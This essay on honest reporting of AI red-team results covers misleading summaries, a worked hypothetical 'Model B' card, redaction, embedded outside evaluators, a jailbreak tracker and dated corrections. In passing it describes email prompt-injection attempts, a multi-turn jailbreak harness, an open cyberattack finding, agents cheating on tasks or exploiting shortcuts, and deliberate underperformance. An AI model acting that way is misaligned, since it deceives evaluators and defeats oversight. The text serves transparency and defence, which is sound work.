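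Claims about likelihood need an argument as well as a count of test results. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the company's models probably don't have a serious hidden tendency to act against its intentions across many situations. The four supporting claims are weaker, two using "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they could fail for different reasons. But if all four relied on tests that the model can recognise, one mistake could undermine them all. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, which a careful reader should check before accepting "very unlikely".

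A developer can make its claims more credible by deciding in advance what results would rule them out. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer records before a test that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill. A higher score will be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. Model B's team could have written a similar rule before the attack period: "If any critical attack works in more than one session in 100 after our fixes, we will not describe the agent as resistant to misuse." The result of 3 in 40 would then have ruled out that description before marketing saw a draft.

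No amount of red teaming alone can support the last claim in the table. Whether a product is safe also depends on who uses it, what they could do without it and how much harm society will accept. If a system card uses the word "safe" at all, the word should refer to the wider assessment, which includes the red-team results.

### True statements that mislead

The simplest way to overstate a result is to give a total without a denominator. "Testers succeeded only three times" could mean three successes in 40 sessions or in 40,000. "We fixed 25 vulnerabilities" has the same problem, because the team may have found 26 or 260.

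An average can hide the most dangerous result. If Model B's developer combines the 300 failed attempts at email theft with the 40 sessions of the cyberattack, it can report that fewer than 1% of 340 attacks succeeded. But the cyberattack alone works in 7.5% of sessions, and a criminal would choose that attack. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than a model's typical one. A red-team summary should likewise give the worst result for each area of harm next to any average.

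Summaries often make results from an earlier version look final by naming only the model. "Model B resisted fraud attempts in the chat product" sounds like a statement about the product on sale, but the team tested fraud only on a checkpoint. The summary should say "a checkpoint of Model B" instead. If most of the results come from checkpoints, it should say so near the top, not in a footnote.

Readers can't check the claim that a model was "extensively tested", because "extensively" has no defined meaning. In an example answer for STREAM, a hypothetical developer instead reports that its internal red team spent six weeks and 240 person-hours developing ways past the safeguards. With these figures, readers can judge whether the team spent too little time.

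The choice of test can also hide a change. OpenAI's card for o3 reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version that required the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. As Reed and colleagues acknowledge, the designers published their recommended method only after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, it would have been accurate to report no improvement on the original test, but probably wrong to conclude that o3 was no better at virology. A red team makes the same mistake if it reports that resistance has not fallen after using attacks too weak to succeed against any version of the model.

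A summary can also mislead by leaving out a comparison. Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the rest. "Somewhat better than our last model" and "about as good as an expert, or better" both describe the same scores, but the second is a much stronger claim. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison overstates the model's performance relative to experts.

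Headings need the same checks as sentences. The goal Anthropic completed in October 2026 is titled "World-class internal red-teaming". Its text is much more carefully worded, with the company's own bug bounties as the comparison. Someone who reads only the title would expect a comparison with the best red teams in the world.

### Model B's summary, written twice

Suppose Model B comes out on 30 April, with code execution limited to vetted security customers. Every sentence in this first summary is true.

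> Before releasing Model B, we ran a six-week red-team programme that covered all five of our priority harms and all four ways of using the model, including voice. Testers spent more than 1,200 hours looking for weaknesses. Of 340 measured attacks on the final version's agent, more than 99% failed, and none of the attempts to steal private email succeeded. When testers found a serious weakness, we added a filter within days, and the original attack then failed in all 20 retests on the agent. We have also limited who can let the agent run code.

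The second summary uses the same evidence.

> Ten employees spent about 1,280 hours attacking Model B between 24 March and 8 April, and an outside biologist helped with one subject. We listed 20 combinations of harm and product and tested 14, 11 of them only on an earlier checkpoint. We did not test the agent for biological weapons or self-harm, or voice for fraud, data theft, cyberattacks or biological weapons. We tested the final version from 20 to 24 April with its customer safeguards on. In 300 attempts using incoming email, based on 15 ideas and all in English, nobody got the agent to send private messages to an unapproved address. The 95% upper bound is 1% per attempt if all attempts were independent, or 18% per idea if versions of an idea succeed or fail together. One critical finding remains open. Despite a new filter, an attack got the agent to help target a company's network in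 3 of 40 sessions (95% interval: 2% to 20%). The original attack also worked on the chat product, where we have not tried new attacks since adding the filter. We then limited code execution to vetted security customers, but the model may still write the code. We have withheld the attack's wording. The table below gives counts for all 14 combinations.

| First summary | Second summary | Reason for the change |
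|---|---|---|
| "Extensively", "six-week" | About 1,280 hours between two dates | Attackers had only 16 of the 42 days |
| "All five" harms and "all four" ways of using the model | 14 of 20 combinations, with the six omissions named | Testing just five well-chosen combinations would have made the first sentence true |
| "The final version", next to the total hours | 11 combinations tested only on a checkpoint | Most of the hours went into a version that customers don't get |
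| "More than 99% failed" | None of 300, and 3 of 40 | The average hid the attack that works |
| "Failed in all 20 retests" | A critical finding "remains open" | Engineers had built the filter to stop that exact attack |
| "We have also limited who can let the agent run code" | The same limit, with its cause and what it leaves open | The first version presents a response to an open finding as an extra precaution |

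The second summary is still incomplete. It doesn't define "critical" or explain who graded the attempts. The results for biological weapons through the developer interface, the third combination tested on the final version, appear only in the table. These details can go below the summary on the card, since the top is for information that would change a customer's decision, such as the open finding and the six omissions.

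The developer's sales staff could fairly object that the second summary makes Model B look worse than a competitor's model that had less testing and a vaguer card. One honest company can't solve this alone, but if customers ask every supplier for the same fields, a blank field will start to look worse than a bad result. In the meantime, the developer can say at the top of the card that a longer list of failures may reflect more thorough testing.

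### What to withhold, and how to admit it

According to the Canadian advice, evaluators may need to withhold datasets with dangerous contents, details of attacks that would help someone misuse a model, and test questions that might end up in a later model's training data. A red team's regression set can fall into all three categories. Publishing it would show attackers how to misuse the model, and the next model might learn from it the right responses to those exact attacks.

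But outsiders can't judge a test if the developer withholds everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest. AAIMES Network is more cautious, warning that developers can use published questions to generate similar training data, so the risk falls substantially only if evaluators hold back a large share. Even a small published sample may be too much if the attacks still work. An old attack that no longer works on any current model would be a safer example.

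An example can also be useful with its dangerous parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question about modifying a pathogen, but black out the pathogen, the gene and the procedure. Readers can still see that a good answer takes several steps and hundreds of words, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. By contrast, the Claude 4 card described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

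A redaction notice should state what kind of material is missing, why, and who has seen it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does this in a few lines. Some of the models' actions had affected real websites, including those of US government agencies. The company says it left out the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gives less detail about each case for the same reason. It also says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

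Giving a reason for each redaction is more helpful than listing several reasons for all of them. In a note on the public version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it has made redactions for reasons including intellectual property and the risk of informing attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some safety information because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be legitimate, but readers should trust the commercial one less because a company has more to gain by stretching it, so they need to know which reason applies to each redaction. Embarrassment is never a good reason to redact, so the number of findings at each severity should stay public even when their contents can't.

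Model B's developer could publish this notice:

> We withheld the wording of our attacks and the rules of our filter because publishing either would help attackers. We withheld nothing for commercial reasons, and the counts include every finding. A government testing institute has the full text and has confirmed that this summary matches it.

The last sentence requires real work from the institute, and the developer should leave it out if nobody has done that work.

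The open cyberattack finding is the hardest case. Publishing it tells attackers that a weakness exists and may encourage them to look for it, but if it is kept secret, customers will connect the agent to their systems without knowing that it can help target a network. For Model B, publication is the better choice, because the developer has already removed code execution for most customers and the summary gives no clue to how the attack works, not even that it takes several messages. If naming the type of harm would lead an attacker straight to the method, the developer could warn affected customers privately first, and the card could state that it omits one critical finding until a given date, since omissions with no end date tend to become permanent.

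The team also needs an internal record, fuller than anything it publishes, that lists the evidence for each sentence in the summary. For "3 of 40 sessions", that means the 40 transcripts, the exact versions of the model and filter, both graders' scores, and any excluded sessions, with the reasons. Someone who didn't write the summary should recalculate each figure from this record before publication. The writer should also keep earlier drafts, so that a reviewer can find out who changed "remains open" to "has been reduced" and whether any new test justified the change.

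A developer can set access to the record in the same layers it uses for publication. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes it harder for a few executives to hide an awkward goal. Transcripts of working attacks need tighter access limits than a roadmap, but Model B's developer could let all its employees compare the public summary with the complete list of findings.

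## Outside review and correction of published results

Even with the fuller summary, Model B's customers have only the developer's word that its testers tried 300 times to steal email and failed every time. An outsider can check such a claim by testing the model, reading the developer's evidence, or working inside the company while its staff produce that evidence.

### Three kinds of check

| Check | What an outsider could confirm about Model B | What could still be wrong |
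|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | Whether the same emails fail against the product on sale | The developer may have left some successes out of its own count |
| Reviewing the evidence | Whether the 40 transcripts of the cyberattack contain exactly three successes | The developer may have handed over an incomplete set |
| Observing from inside | Whether staff dropped results or changed the definition of success after a bad test | A few observers can't watch every team, and may not be free to publish what they see |

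METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its staff have worked inside the company.

Reviewing a developer's evidence can catch errors that testing the model would not reveal. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to an internal survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small to be much evidence about risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

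Reviewers have to trust the developer to hand over everything relevant, because the documents they receive can't prove that no others exist. Anthropic did supply drafts both with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

Outside review can take place independently of a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, which suits models that may never be released publicly. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

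### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it. In a red-team exercise, they could therefore see a failed checkpoint that never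 appears in the system card.

Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, including in how such tests go wrong. They must also be independent, which means they hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of them. These terms don't apply to everything METR writes about the company. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published five days after the announcement, so readers need to check the terms of each report.

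METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how such terms can work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

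Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the basis for the conclusion is missing, but they can't check it themselves.

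Access to private documents also showed that Anthropic's public wording differed from its internal wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

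That difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, a view nobody could have reached from the public wording alone.

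### OpenAI's guidance on outside tests

Anthropic's arrangement mainly settles who gets access and what they may publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) covers how to design a test and report it. It recommends that evaluators state whether their test supports the claim that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that it does better than another model under the same conditions.

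The right test set-up depends on the claim being tested. This applies especially to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. Two models being compared should run in the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses. A test of safeguards needs the strongest attack that the expected attacker could plausibly carry out. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that reapplied a jailbreak throughout a long conversation. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, and a tester typing single messages might have missed how effective it could be.

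A bigger budget can make an unlikely attack look easy, so it isn't always better. Model B's developer tested whether a stranger with no special knowledge of AI could steal email. If an outside expert later succeeded with a custom harness and a month of work, that would be an important finding about experts, but it wouldn't disprove the developer's narrower claim about non-experts.

Outside results can be wrong too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. OpenAI recommends that every report explain how testers checked for shortcuts, refusals, impossible tasks, test material in the training data, and deliberate underperformance. Since GPT-5, it has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning so they can check for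 these problems.

The playbook has no rules on who pays the evaluator or who controls publication. It also does not cover tests for misalignment, which are a large part of what embedded evaluators do. A developer would therefore need terms like Anthropic's as well as technical guidance like OpenAI's.

### Payment, access and control over publication

The objection about payment applies most clearly to Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture could survive without that money, but its evaluators might lose their jobs, so the arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own condition of financial independence.

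Anthropic replies that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, but it will get weaker the longer the arrangement lasts.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but it is much harder to tell whether they have softened its judgement.

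Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss a government examiner. The October arrangement doesn't resolve this problem. The objection about staffing is weaker when evaluators find a problem. In early 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But it would be little reassurance if a team of six found nothing in a company of Anthropic's size.

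In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI instead gives each group the access its assessment needs. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers one large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. That may be enough to answer a defined question, but an evaluator confined to one run is less likely to find a problem that nobody asked about.

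Apollo's terms for publication are more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

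Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors normally check a company's claims against accepted standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't develop those methods and have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

Developers can argue that disclosing some evidence would help competitors build dangerous models sooner. This is plausible for research methods and computing plans but much less convincing for red-team results, since a competitor gains almost nothing from knowing how many attempts testers made or which version they attacked. When a redaction is disputed, a developer could let someone it doesn't employ decide whether the information belongs to an agreed category of redactable material.

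### What Gray Swan's tracker can test

Other outsiders, such as Gray Swan, need no special access. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had published 78 model reports in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The table shows figures from three of them. The weapons figures are the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the cheating figures are the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

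| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

An outside tester can compare developers in a way that their system cards can't, because each developer uses its own tests. The tester can also check a developer's account of its progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. The 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra neither supports nor contradicts this, because checking it would also require the predecessor's result on the same private test. If a developer claimed an improvement and an outside test of both versions showed the opposite, the developer would owe its customers an explanation.

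A tracker and a system card can give different rates for the same model and both be correct. For example, a card might report that 25% of requests produced unsafe help at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, that is about the same result as a 2.9% chance of unsafe help per attempt. The card may also cover the model without its production safeguards, while outsiders often reach it through a product with filters. Prompts, graders and dates can differ as well.

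Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that they stay out of training data. If a model resists its developer's attacks much better than private ones of similar difficulty, it may have learned to resist only the attacks it was trained on. To check, the developer and Gray Swan could agree on the model version, safeguards and definition of a successful attack, then each run a sample of the other's prompts. Gray Swan would have to retire any prompts it shared.

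Private questions also make it harder for outsiders to check Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in the results. A security company may gain customers when models look easy to break. The tracker also includes results for a version of the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". In Gray Swan's November contest, Nemotron without that label was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding, so a better score for the Cygnet version would advertise the company.

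Gray Swan has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a public list of changes. It also hides the models' names from participants in its public contests, which stops them from favouring a developer. These are good precautions, but another organisation should repeat any result that a customer plans to rely on heavily.

### When a published report needs amending

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a failure that outside testers of the public product could not have found. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

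Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even some of the attackers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired someone planning an attack, for example as a red-team tester. A company that recruits testers through vendors therefore has to account for the possibility that an attacker will gain access by being hired.

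Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises, leaving 62. This is fairly reassuring about open misuse, but the search covered what people had typed, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

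The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in February to "low". This change is separate from the classifier gap, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the February rating was wrong, because the new report covered the period to 15 July and included newer models. The classifier gap, by contrast, was already nine months old in February, so anyone who believed then that the filters covered all use of the models was mistaken.

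A developer should distinguish an update, which describes a change since publication, from a correction, which fixes something that was wrong or misleading when published. A new jailbreak usually calls for an update. The statement "we found no successful attack in 300 attempts" is still true, but customers need to know about the jailbreak if it is serious. The developer should issue a correction if it misreported a count, a version or a safeguard, or if a true statement left out something that would have changed a reader's decision.

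Anthropic described the gap publicly about four months after closing it. Investigating 133 million exchanges takes time, and a company that publishes risk reports every few months will be tempted to save bad news for the next one. But once the filters were running, a short notice would have given attackers little help. A developer can announce the error first and add the investigation's findings later.

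### Making dated corrections

METR's reviews are a good model for keeping old and new versions of a report separate, so that revisions don't hide the first version's weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 separately, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. For the February section on automated research, METR recommended that people read its original review, which assessed Anthropic's original text.

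Model B's developer could use this procedure:

1. Give every published summary a date and a version number, and keep each old version online.
2. Publish an address for reporting errors, and have someone outside the launch team decide which reports are valid.
3. If an error could affect customers' safety, add a notice within two working days that the result is under review, even if the cause is still unclear.
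4. Use the internal record to find every other sentence that relies on the faulty figure, including sentences in sales material and in later system cards.
5. Publish the old statement, the corrected one, the date and cause of the error, and any conclusion that changes.
6. Tell outside reviewers and any regulator that received the original, because their conclusions may depend on it.
7. Set a date for any remaining work, and report the result even if it changes nothing.

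Suppose a tester discovers in June that the test mail server had rejected some of the 300 emails as spam. The developer could publish this notice at the top of the summary:

> Correction, 12 June. On 30 April we reported that nobody obtained private email in 300 attempts. Sixty of those attempts never reached the assistant, because our test mail server rejected them. The correct result is none in 240 attempts, based on 12 ideas instead of 15. The 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2% per attempt if all attempts were independent, or from 18% to 22% per idea if versions of an idea succeed or fail together. A tester found the error on 10 June. We will run the missing attempts on the current version and report the result here by 26 June. The original summary remains available.

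If one of the 60 new attempts succeeds, the developer should publish it as a separate finding with its own date and model version. The April result would still be no successes in 240 attempts, because the new attempts were made on a later version of the product.
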